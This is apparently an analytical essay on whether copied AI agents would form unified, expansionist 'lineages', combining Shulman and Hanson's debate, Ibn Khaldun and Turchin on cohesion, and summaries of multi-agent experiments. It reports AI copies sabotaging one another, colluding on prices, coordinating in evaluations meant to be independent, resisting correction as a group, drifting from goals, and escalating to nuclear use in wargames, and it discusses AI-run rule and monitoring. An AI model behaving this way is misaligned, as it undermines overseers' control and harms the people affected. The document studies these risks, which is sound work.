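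In Shulman's crowded labour market, these advantages let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware. A country that banned them would fall behind countries that did not. Superorganisms would also be more willing to go to war. In Shulman's hypothetical war, one could strike first even though retaliation would destroy 90% of its members, because it could use the spoils to replace them.

This last step works only if there are just two powers. If a third power of equal size stayed out of the war, the attacker would end up with a tenth of that power's population and have to rebuild before the third power took advantage. The attacker would also need to capture hardware that its own weapons had not destroyed.

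Shulman expects superorganisms to predominate unless a world authority controls the competition. Copies of a single saved state could then staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with up to one copy watching each of the other residents. Shulman notes that such a force could protect either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

### What carries over to present-style AI

An emulation would inherit a human fear of death. A language model gets its attitudes from training, although it could pick up some human feelings about death from human writing. This difference makes some of Shulman's steps easier with language models. Developers already start many tasks from the same weights and discard the running copies afterwards, and they already train variants of a model and keep the best. These practices do not require a theory of personal identity. Copying a worker at its best loses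 most of its benefit, because a model does not get tired or bored.

Testing motives carries over much less well. Training can produce motives unlike any human's, and a model may notice that it is being tested. Testing single copies also leaves the behaviour of a large group uncertain. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites research in which agents that each accept correction form a group that does not accept it.

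Saved copies of an AI would still help a ruler whose tests were imperfect. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests checking an AI that enforces a constitution by reloading its original version. But an AI governor restarted from a saved copy every morning would depend on notes from the day before, and those notes could pass on mistakes or bad ideas.

### Hanson's reply

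Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, arguing that evolution and human organisations have both produced strong loyalty mainly on small scales. The parts of one brain share values more than the members of a species do, and the staff of a firm share them more than the citizens of a nation do. Hanson suspects that sharing values takes more resources as groups grow. A mind may not store its values separately from the rest of its thinking, so copies that adapt to different conditions could develop different values. Finding and correcting these differences would take resources.

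The historical pattern is weak evidence about software, because large human groups never had a way to copy values exactly. Leafcutter ants, whose colonies consist of close relatives, cooperate in the millions. The difficulty of adapting to local conditions is a better objection, and Hanson adds that relying on one version of a mind would slow innovation. Copies that specialised in different jobs might be impossible to merge, and a single copy chosen for its average performance across jobs would do each one worse than a specialist.

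Current AI systems avoid part of this problem because they can specialise without changes to their weights. Anthropic gave 45 agents a discussion forum and identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents built their own tools and began to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Hanson's objection still applies when a job requires further training, because each specialist then has its own weights.

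Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could supply most of the gains Shulman attributes to shared values. An emulation could agree, before anyone creates it, that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computing. Lineages would need property rights anyway to stop theft by other lineages, so applying them among copies would take little extra effort. This seems right for a factory but works less well for an army, because somebody has to enforce the contracts, and Gallienus was killed by the men who should have enforced the law for him.

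One reader of Hanson's post objected that which values the copies share matters more than whether they share values. If every emulation put the individual above everything else, sharing that value would not keep them united.

### When copies become rivals

Shulman's argument needs copies whose goals do not conflict, and exact copying produces them only if the original already cared more about the state of the world than about its own place in it. Two copies of a general who wants to be emperor would describe their goal in the same words, but only one of them could achieve it. They would not have this conflict if the original just wanted Rome to have a capable emperor, whoever that was.

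Copies of a present-day AI model can come into conflict when their instructions differ, even though they share the same weights. Anthropic told three copies of one model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking one another out and shutting down one another's work. In 120 runs for each model, copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their original instructions.

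Agents can also come into conflict when they serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) simulated groups of users who had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a food order. In all four settings, the groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped the agents that shared a budget. A ruler who gives every copy compatible orders should therefore have fewer conflicts than one whose governors each give orders to their own copies.

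A ruler served by a million AI copies might have no quarrelling generals, but the copies could still act together against the ruler, as a palace guard could. Anthropic told between three and eight agents to maximise their own profits as competing sellers. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round; without one, they matched prices through the public listings. Anderson describes agents that coordinated in evaluations where they were supposed to work independently. Some justified continuing by saying that their peers were doing the same.

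### How well teams of agents work

Hanson also points out that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. The best results from AI teams suggest that good organisation can overcome this problem on some very large jobs. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects. About 100 mathematicians had written the original proof in more than 500 articles. The agents' version has about 43 million lines, and the work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record.

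Anthropic's second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required even less human direction than its first. One researcher and dozens of agents produced the first in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which pieces still needed proof. Martin reports that in November, one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. They used a third as many tokens as the first team and wrote a proof a seventh as long, although they started with 47 results from the earlier effort.

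Computers checked every step of these proofs, so the lead agent did not have to trust its helpers. An emperor had no such check on a governor's accounts, and an AI ruler would not have one for most political decisions either.

Teams of agents have done much worse on tasks where each member holds part of the information. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compared teams with a single agent that saw everything. Teams of two lost 15% to 49% of the single agent's success rate, and teams of fifty lost 80% to 100% of it on the harder tasks. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found a similar loss in pairs and traced it mainly to the agents' conversations rather than their reasoning. The agents failed to establish what each of them knew or to combine it.

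Adding agents often makes each one less useful. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a team from 10 to 20 agents cut the efficiency of GPT-5-mini from 95% to 30%, though total output still generally rose for the more competent models. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 arrangements with equal computing power and found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could get more than 45% of a task right. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a study of seven popular systems for running agent teams. These systems often performed only slightly better than a single agent, and their failures included conflicting assumptions and stopping too early.

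Many of these results come from older models, and newer ones coordinate better. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favored the wrong option and facts known to only one of them favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. In a project to build a computer game, older models often produced conflicting work and abandoned it. Some newer models avoided conflict by rarely editing one another's files, and only Sonnet 5 shared files and still had most of its work accepted.

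A human bureaucracy is a more relevant comparison for AI copies running an empire than a single agent that knows everything, because an empire has far too much work for one agent. Human officials also misunderstand one another and sometimes lie about it. Copies that lose half their potential output to bad coordination may still govern better than a rival's officials if there are ten times as many copies.

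### One flaw in every copy

Copies tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started working together on a game, 18 chose the same name for their own version of the code. This was harmless, but agents that shared a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

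The same uniformity could let a local revolt spread everywhere. Aurelian recovered Gaul in 274 because armies elsewhere in the empire were still loyal to him. If one model commanded every army, an argument or forged document that persuaded one commander to revolt might persuade them all, and restoring the model from a saved state would restore the same flaw. A rival with a stolen copy of the weights could search for such a flaw in private. But once the owner finds the flaw and trains the model to remove it, every commander can be replaced with the corrected version within hours.

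Anderson recommends using different models to monitor agents, ideally models from different families. Diocletian separated governors from troops for a similar purpose. Such monitoring would make a lineage somewhat less unified, because the monitors would have different ancestors and perhaps different aims.

### Whether unity favours expansion

Anderson argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck working alone and look for helpers, and within a group, an agent that acquires a more ambitious goal has more reason to spread it. Attempts to break up such groups would also leave the most persistent groups in place. The evidence so far is mixed, since the group in Anderson's main example stuck to the modest goal of getting the answers to its tests. The argument also applies better to usurpers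 than to a lineage under firm control, where the centre chooses the goal.

Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* gives preliminary reasons to think that competition between replicating organisations of people and AI agents would favour cohesion. But a cohesive organisation can have almost any goal, and good coordination would help it as much in protecting a forest as in seizing a province.

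Unity may also help expansionists more for a less direct reason, which is that a larger polity needs more generals, any of whom might rebel. Suppose each general has a 1% chance of rebelling in any year, independently of the others. A polity with five generals gets through about 95% of years without a revolt, and a polity with forty gets through only 67%. If identical copies held all these posts and rebelled together or not at all, both polities would get through 99% of years. That is a gain of 4 percentage points for the small polity and 32 for the large one, so rulers who want a large polity benefit most.

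This trade-off also has a drawback for the large polity, because any revolt would now involve all its agents and leave no loyal army to put it down. If the risk of revolt were 1% a year, the chance of at least one revolt in a century would be 63%. An expansionist lineage would need a much lower risk to hold its conquests for long.

Restrained polities can also use reliable agents to stop members from expanding without permission. The younger Cato, a Roman senator, proposed handing Caesar over to the Germans for attacking them during a truce, but the Senate did not do it, and Caesar kept his army.

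## Loss of cohesion over generations

Within a few generations, many conquering groups lost cohesion, the readiness of members to act together and make sacrifices for the group. The founders would risk death for one another, but their great-grandchildren often had to pay outsiders to fight. This loss may have limited how long conquerors could keep expanding. An AI lineage might escape this limit because copies of an AI system do not grow up in luxury, as conquerors' descendants often did.

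### Ibn Khaldun on group feeling

The classic account of this decline comes from Ibn Khaldun's *Muqaddimah*, finished in 1377. His central idea is *asabiyya*, translated as group feeling or solidarity. He argued that only a group with *asabiyya* can found a dynasty, and that desert life produces a lot of it because people there are poor, have to be brave, and rely on their relatives for protection.

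Holding power then destroys the group's cohesion. The founder's relatives helped him win and could also replace him, so rulers humiliate them, kill some, and surround themselves with clients who are not kin. Wealth softens the soldiers, and their children grow up knowing only luxury. As the loyal group shrinks, it can no longer guard distant provinces, where rebels establish their own rule. Money also runs short. The dynasty lived simply and taxed lightly when it was young, but it now spends heavily on palaces and soldiers' pay, and covers the gap by imposing customs duties and seizing its tax collectors' fortunes.

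In the *Muqaddimah*, Ibn Khaldun writes that dynasties seldom last more than three generations of 40 years each. The first generation keeps its desert toughness and shares power. The second settles into town life and lets one man rule, but still remembers the first. The third has forgotten the desert and needs others to defend it. He says a family's prestige lasts four generations. The founder earns it, his son learns from him, his grandson imitates them, and his great-grandson thinks the prestige is his by birth.

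The Almohads, a Berber dynasty, fit this timetable well. They took Marrakesh in 1147 and lost it 122 years later. The Abbasid caliphs do not fit it, because they kept their title from 750 until the Mongols took Baghdad in 1258. From the ninth century on, however, their Turkish soldiers often controlled them.

Ibn Khaldun explained how a dynasty can survive after losing its cohesion. After a long period of rule, people obey from habit and can hardly imagine revolt, so the dynasty can rely on mercenaries and may even be safer from rebels than before. A state can therefore outlive its cohesion by centuries, which makes his theory hard to test by measuring how long states last.

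### Turchin's frontier model

Peter Turchin turned Ibn Khaldun's idea into mathematics in the early 2000s. According to the economist Arnold Kling's Econlib review of *War and Peace and War*, Turchin expects solidarity to form where very different peoples meet. On such frontiers, each side may doubt that the other is fully human, and the danger makes people on the same side cooperate. Turchin's examples include the Mongols, the Muscovites and the European settlers of North America. When a frontier people builds an empire, the frontier moves away from its homeland, and people there stop feeling threatened and gradually lose their solidarity.

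A simple version of the model treats a state as a strip of land running inward from a frontier:

dA/dt = cAS(1 − A/h) − a

dS/dt = r(1 − A/2b)S(1 − S)

Here A is the depth of the strip and S is the average solidarity of its people, between 0 and 1. In the first equation, c measures how effectively solidarity produces conquest, h is the depth at which distance stops further conquest, and a is the pressure from rivals. In the second, r is the growth rate of solidarity at the frontier. The rate falls linearly with distance from the frontier and reaches zero at distance b, beyond which solidarity decays. Averaging over the whole strip gives the factor 1 − A/2b.

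Suppose b is 200 kilometres and h is 2,000. Average solidarity rises until the state is 400 kilometres deep and falls after that. The state can keep expanding for a while on the solidarity its founders built up, but eventually it has too little to hold off its rivals, and it shrinks. It does not settle at 400 kilometres, because the balance there is unstable whenever h is more than four times b.

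In this model, an AI lineage that kept its solidarity fixed at a high level would keep growing until distance stopped it, at close to 2,000 kilometres if its rivals were weak. A state less than 400 kilometres deep would gain little from fixed solidarity, because its solidarity is already rising. The loss of cohesion therefore limits large powers, and removing it would favour expansion.

Kling objects that Turchin defines solidarity too loosely. To test whether the more united group generally wins, researchers need a measure of unity that doesn't depend on who won. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* reviews 127 works in the field Turchin founded and reports that researchers have applied the field's main theory of political instability more often than they have really tested it (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026).

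A model in which comfort doesn't erode solidarity fits the historical record about as well. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) simulates Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Each state reserves 5% of what its land can support for a class of warriors. Once a state can't expand further, its warriors keep multiplying and compete for a fixed amount of wealth. When they reach 85% of the number that some region can support, the state splits in two and civil war begins.

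An earlier version of Bennett's model accounted for 60% of the regional variation in time spent under large states during those 3,000 years. A model by Turchin and colleagues, in which states gain and lose cooperative traits, accounted for up to 65%. Maps of past empires therefore help little in choosing between the two explanations.

The explanations have opposite implications for AI. In Bennett's model, civil war follows when expansion stops, so a state that was content with its borders would probably reach it sooner than one that kept conquering. An AI lineage can decide how many copies to run and does not need new provinces to occupy the surplus. If Bennett is right, AI lineages that held back from expanding would avoid a penalty that historical states faced, and selection for expansion would be weaker.

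### Whether states become more fragile with age

If cohesion decays, older states should be more likely to fall. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in *The vulnerability of aging states* using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death at each age. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first 200 years and then levelled off.

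*States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) describes the two data sets behind this result. MOROS covers 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and Seshat covers 291 polities. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) states that some MOROS entries came from Seshat, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

Two other studies found no effect of age:

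| Study | Cases | Risk of ending |
|---|---|---|
| Arbesman (2011) | 41 or 42 empires, 3000 BC to AD 600 | Constant, with an average life of about 220 years |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 states and 291 polities | Rises for about 200 years, then levels off |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires over about 5,000 years | Constant, with an average life of 298 years |

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, tested Arbesman's result on more cases. With an average life of 298 years and a constant risk of ending, about one empire in 300 would end each year, whether it is 20 or 200 years old. The data are compatible with this, but Ciliberti notes that they do not prove it, and a sample of 168 could be too small to reveal a moderate rise in risk.

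The results also depend on what counts as an ending. Ciliberti treats the Roman and Byzantine Empires as one but counts each Chinese dynasty separately. An end date in MOROS can mark a complete collapse, a coup, or a change of government such as Rome's from republic to empire. The results vary with the unit studied as well. Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* finds that the endings of whole civilisations cluster at older ages. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* reports that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate for over two thousand years, and that half lasted no more than ten years.

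A mix of strong and weak states can't by itself explain the rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found. If each state had its own constant risk, the weak ones would fall first and the average risk among the survivors would go down. The rise is therefore moderate evidence that young states have some advantage that wears off. The earlier loss of weak states could help explain why the risk stops rising after two centuries.

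### Other reasons why older states might fall

Loss of cohesion is only one possible reason why states might become more vulnerable as they age. Scheffer and colleagues also suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, and institutions that take too much from the population. Irrigation, for example, can slowly build up salt in fields, and the resulting poor harvests would weaken even a united ruling group. A new state may also have formed while its neighbours were weak, perhaps because the same collapse had ruined them all, and its risk would rise as they recovered.

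People sometimes blame an outside shock for a decline that began earlier. Tim Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, told Washington State University that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, whose effects depend on a society's internal condition. The Pueblo farmers of what is now the south-western United States went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* suggests that a contagious collapse of trust in the old way of life can drive such changes. This resembles Ibn Khaldun's idea but concerns the trust of a whole society rather than the loyalty of a conquering group.

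Ciliberti's data on size also give the theory only partial support. Ibn Khaldun expected an ageing dynasty to lose territory from the edges inward. Empires that lasted more than 300 years did tend to shrink over the last fifth of their lives, but those that ended sooner typically grew to their greatest size and then fell without shrinking first. Ciliberti estimates size by counting how many modern countries an empire covered, which is crude for a single empire but less so for averages.

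Lifespans alone can't separate these causes. A direct test would follow something like desertion, or reliance on hired soldiers, within many states over time.

### Four sources of instability

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four reasons past governments failed to last and argue that each could matter much less for a government run by AI.

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Foreigners can also undermine a government without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Forethought's remedy is a world government, which would leave no foreigners to intervene.

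Ageing and death force every human regime to find new leaders, who may want different things. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Forethought contrasts this with Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator, who rules for around 12 years, would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators lose power to people around them before old age can remove them.

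A few ageless dictators could rule much longer than average, though. If they lasted 16 years on average and faced a constant risk of losing power, about one in 500 would still be in power after a century. The true proportion could be higher, because dictators who survive their dangerous first years tend to become more secure.

Even when a dictator dies in office, the regime usually survives. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor argue in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that such deaths rarely create an opening for change. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that they studied all 79 cases from 1946 to 2012, and that the regime was still intact a year later in 87% of them, compared with 43% after dictators left power in other ways. The comparison is slightly biased, because a dictator who dies in office probably had a strong regime to begin with. A regime can also survive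 while its aims change. The Chinese Communist Party kept power when Mao Zedong died in 1976, but within a few years Deng Xiaoping had reversed much of Mao's economic policy. Such changes matter more here than the extra four years, and AI rulers that never had to hand over power could avoid them.

The third cause Forethought gives is new technology, which can favour new values. Farming let people live close together in large groups, which favoured hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop once people or AI systems had invented every major technology. They might stop mattering earlier if one coalition was so far ahead that no invention could let a rival overtake it.

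The last cause is internal rebellion. A coup needs soldiers or officials who join it or stand aside, and loyal AI systems in those posts would do neither. A popular revolt against a government with overwhelming force would have little chance.

Forethought states that these arguments concern what is feasible, mostly for an institution that already dominates the world. Competing AI lineages would still face two of the four causes. Rivals could attack, and new technology could favour a rival's values, probably more often than in the past if AI speeds up invention. Only succession and rebellion, the causes closest to what Ibn Khaldun described, would lose their force.

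### Goal drift in AI agents

Forethought lists the usual reasons people's values change: hunger and other bodily conditions, age, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Luxury changed the soldiers Ibn Khaldun described mainly through their bodies, their upbringing and the company they kept. The designers of an AI system could leave out most of these influences, and its owner could restore it to a saved state. But what it learns on a long project might still change its goals.

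Researchers have begun to measure how far AI systems drift from their goals. In 2025, Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave language models a goal in a simulated stock-trading task and pressured them to pursue a different one. Every model drifted to some extent, though the best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. As the record of the task grew longer, the models became more likely to continue patterns in it, and this tendency correlated with more drift.

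*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which mostly resisted the pressure. But many drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This is a little like succession in Ibn Khaldun's ruling families, where each generation learns from how the previous one behaved.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that three models working on programming tasks under explicit rules broke a rule more often when it conflicted with values they held strongly, such as privacy and security. Agents that a ruler orders to behave ruthlessly might therefore drift back towards the restraint their developers trained into them. Agents trained to be ruthless could likewise drift back towards ruthlessness when ordered to show restraint.

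An agent can also keep its goal but lose the ability to pursue it. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had models run a simulated vending-machine business over long periods. Every model failed in some runs, for example after misreading a delivery schedule, and the failures did not cluster around the point when the model's working memory filled up.

All of these models are several releases old, and none of the tests lasted close to a generation. The tests show that AI agents can drift and that newer models can resist simple pressure. These results fit neither perfect stability nor a decline as regular as the one Ibn Khaldun described.

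AI copies can also drift from their original values without losing cohesion. Copies that drift in different directions may start to work against one another, although majority votes among them could correct much of this. But if they all respond to the same pressure in the same way, they stay united and acquire a new aim together. An AI lineage could therefore lose its founders' values without the infighting that made old dynasties easy to conquer.

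### Whether stable values are an advantage

A lineage that never changes may lose to rivals that do. While Japan was isolated, its rulers almost completely suppressed guns, a policy that remained stable only because no outsider forced them to compete. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to rearm, presumably because it feared well-armed foreigners. The shogunate fell 15 years later.

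But this example concerns a method, and an AI lineage could change its methods without changing its aims. If stable aims required nothing else, they would be an advantage, because the lineage would never use its gains for something its founders did not want.

The objection is stronger when a lineage has to give something up to keep its aims stable. Some of the safeguards that Forethought describes would require this. A very cautious institution could avoid unfamiliar ideas, halt technological progress, or rely on a less capable kind of AI because that AI's goals were more stable. Forethought acknowledges that better AI would threaten an institution that relied on the less capable kind, and that the institution might have to stop others from developing it. A lineage with strong rivals could not count on stopping them.

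Even ordinary checking takes time. Suppose two lineages start at the same size and double with each new generation of models. One needs six months per generation, and the other needs seven because it spends a month testing whether each successor shares its values. After seven years the first has gone through 14 generations and the second 12, so the lineage that skips the test is four times as large.

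The careless lineage's original values may not have spread as much as the lineage itself. If 5% of its systems lose them in each generation, about half still have them after 14 generations, and those systems alone outnumber the careful lineage by almost two to one. The careful lineage's values become more widespread than its rival's only if more than about 9.4% of the rival's systems lose theirs in each generation. If the lineages grew by only 10% per generation instead of doubling, that threshold would fall to about 1.4%. Checking therefore puts a lineage at the greatest disadvantage during fast growth, when it is replacing its models most often.

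The time a lineage needs to check a successor probably also depends on the values it wants to pass on. A lineage that wants as many chips as possible can test a successor partly by counting the chips it acquires. One that wants to expand only with the consent of those affected has to test what its successor treats as consent, including in situations that have not yet come up. Restrained values like this would take longer to pass on safely, even if the lineage was just as united and capable.

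## The speed of growth and decision

A month spent testing a successor matters much more in a contest that lasts a few years than in one that lasts centuries. AI could speed up competition in three ways. Competitors might decide faster, and so respond to events sooner. They might grow faster, so that their shares of the world's resources shift more each year. Their generations might also turn over faster, as new models replace old ones. These changes would affect selection differently, and faster turnover could even weaken it.

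### How slow growth helped Britain's rivals

Assadi uses Britain's rise from about 1% of world output to about 15% to show what a head start in growth can do. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated a smaller rise, from about 3% in 1700 to 9% in 1870. On his figures, Britain's economy grew only about 0.7% a year faster than the rest of the world's, but did so for 170 years.

That gave other countries plenty of time to copy British methods. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789 and had Arkwright-style machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. By 1913, Germany was making more than twice as much steel as Britain.

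Britain used its temporary industrial lead to expand. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, for example, steamships helped a fairly small British force defeat the Chinese empire. But Britain probably industrialised first for reasons such as cheap coal, and its desire for territory may have contributed little. Biologists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a useless gene becomes common because it sits close to a useful one. Hitchhiking qualifies as selection under the Price equation, which measures only whether the holders of a value grew faster. If the first industrial power had preferred not to expand, that preference would have gained influence in the same way.

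A sudden lead in AI could likewise spread whatever values the leader happened to have. It would favour expansionist values only if developers with those values were more likely to take the lead, perhaps because they skipped safety tests.

### Two equal powers at different speeds

Suppose two powers start out equal and grow at steady, continuously compounding rates. The time it takes the faster one to become R times as large as the other is

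T = ln R/(g₁ − g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are their yearly growth rates. The gap between the rates determines how quickly the lead opens up.

| | 3% against 2% | 100% against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Lead after four years | 4% | 7.4 times as large |
| Time until one is twice as large | 69 years | 17 months |
| Time until one is ten times as large | 230 years | 4.6 years |

At the higher rates, one power doubles every 8 months and the other every 17. No large economy has ever grown nearly that fast, but sales of AI computing power have been growing almost as fast as the first power.

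States often take years to form alliances and develop weapons. Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, and France and Russia did not complete their alliance against Germany until early 1894. HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, entered service in December 1906, and the first German equivalent followed almost three years later. The American F-35 fighter took about 14 years to go from the main development contract to the first combat-ready squadron. If an alliance takes four years to form, the faster-growing power gets 4% ahead of its rival in that time at the lower growth rates, and becomes more than seven times as large at the higher rates.

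Assadi imagines a future acceleration that takes one country from about 15% of world output, roughly the share of China or the United States today, to 95%. If the country outgrew the rest of the world by one percentage point a year, the rise would take nearly 470 years. With a gap of 50 points, it would take less than ten years.

Several countries might instead accelerate at about the same time, which Assadi thinks could leave the balance of power much as it was. How close together they would have to start depends on how fast they grow. If a country begins growing at 100% a year while its rival stands still, it will be 2.7 times as large after one year. A rival that then starts growing at the same rate will never close that gap. With 3% growth, a year's delay would leave the rival only 3% behind.

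Even a huge economic lead might not make conquest possible. Assadi suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5% of world output could have considerable leverage over one with 95%. The more technology favours defence, the larger a growth lead has to be before one power can overwhelm the others. Such technology would protect a restrained power's territory, but that power could still direct only 5% of the world's resources according to its values. But a technology that blocked nuclear missiles could allow conquest without a great lead in wealth.

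### Faster generations

If expansionist values give a lineage an advantage in each generation, faster generations let that advantage compound sooner. But the advantage may instead depend on calendar time, for example if it comes from building power stations more quickly. In that case, faster generations give values more opportunities to drift without adding to the advantage.

Suppose expansionist systems grow 5% more per year than restrained ones, and 1% of them lose their expansionist values each time they train a new generation. If they train one generation a year, the growth advantage easily outweighs the losses, but if they train five, the losses are slightly larger and expansionist values slowly disappear. Some restrained systems would also lose their values in training, so with very fast turnover the outcome would depend mostly on which values training tends to produce.

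Rapid invention could also weaken selection. Assadi mentions the saying that generals always fight the last war, which makes sense only if each war differs a lot from the one before. Similarly, an institution that suits one level of technology may not have time to spread before the next level makes it a handicap. This argument applies more to a particular kind of army or government than to a general appetite for resources, because more resources are useful at almost any level of technology.

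### Is AI development speeding up?

The evidence from late 2026 mostly concerns how quickly developers improve their models, which affects how soon each generation replaces the last. In October, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) points out that he did not claim this process runs on its own.

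Both statements could be true if people still do the slowest parts of the work. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Google also released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but they were more like variants of one generation than four successive generations, because each offered a different balance between speed and depth.

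OpenAI's data seem to show a sharper change. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record's 13 models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

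This may be a one-off jump. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and got the benefit of two years of ordinary research at once. Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes models better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

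METR also spent 11 weeks examining progress at Anthropic and estimated that benchmark progress had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The 1.9-fold estimate drops to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

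Forecasts based on these results differ widely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much more sceptical. Benchmark trends suggest that AI can complete tasks of a certain length 80% of the time, and Naam compares that length with data on real work at two companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

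On balance, AI seems to be speeding up at least some of the work of building its successors. Signs of this have appeared at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic within months of one another, which looks more like Assadi's case of simultaneous acceleration than Britain's long head start. But all three companies are American, so the acceleration could still be very uneven between countries.

### Faster decisions

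Fast decisions let a competitor act before its rivals can respond, though they don't enlarge its share by themselves. They can also leave less time for restraint. In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers debated for six days before announcing how they would respond to the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many of them initially favoured an air strike, but they settled on a naval blockade. In December, Kennedy said they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had needed to act within the first 24 hours.

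An AI system might be able to do six days of thinking in a few minutes, so it could decide quickly without being hasty. But it might not use that time to find a peaceful way out. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

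The models took turns in these games, so none could win by thinking faster than its opponent. The results therefore show how willing the models were to escalate under pressure, but provide little evidence about the advantage of speed. Threats also led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. If real conflicts went the same way, aggressive systems would often get a damaging war instead of an easy gain, and selection for aggression would be weaker.

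Models also differ, and developers and users can change how they behave. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues compared seven models on a large set of foreign-policy scenarios and found that some, such as Qwen2 72B, recommended escalation more than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The same year, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated an earlier wargame with two simple, non-technical changes that substantially reduced escalation. A government could probably get a more cautious AI adviser than Payne's results suggest, at least in ordinary conditions, but it could also get a reckless one if it wanted.

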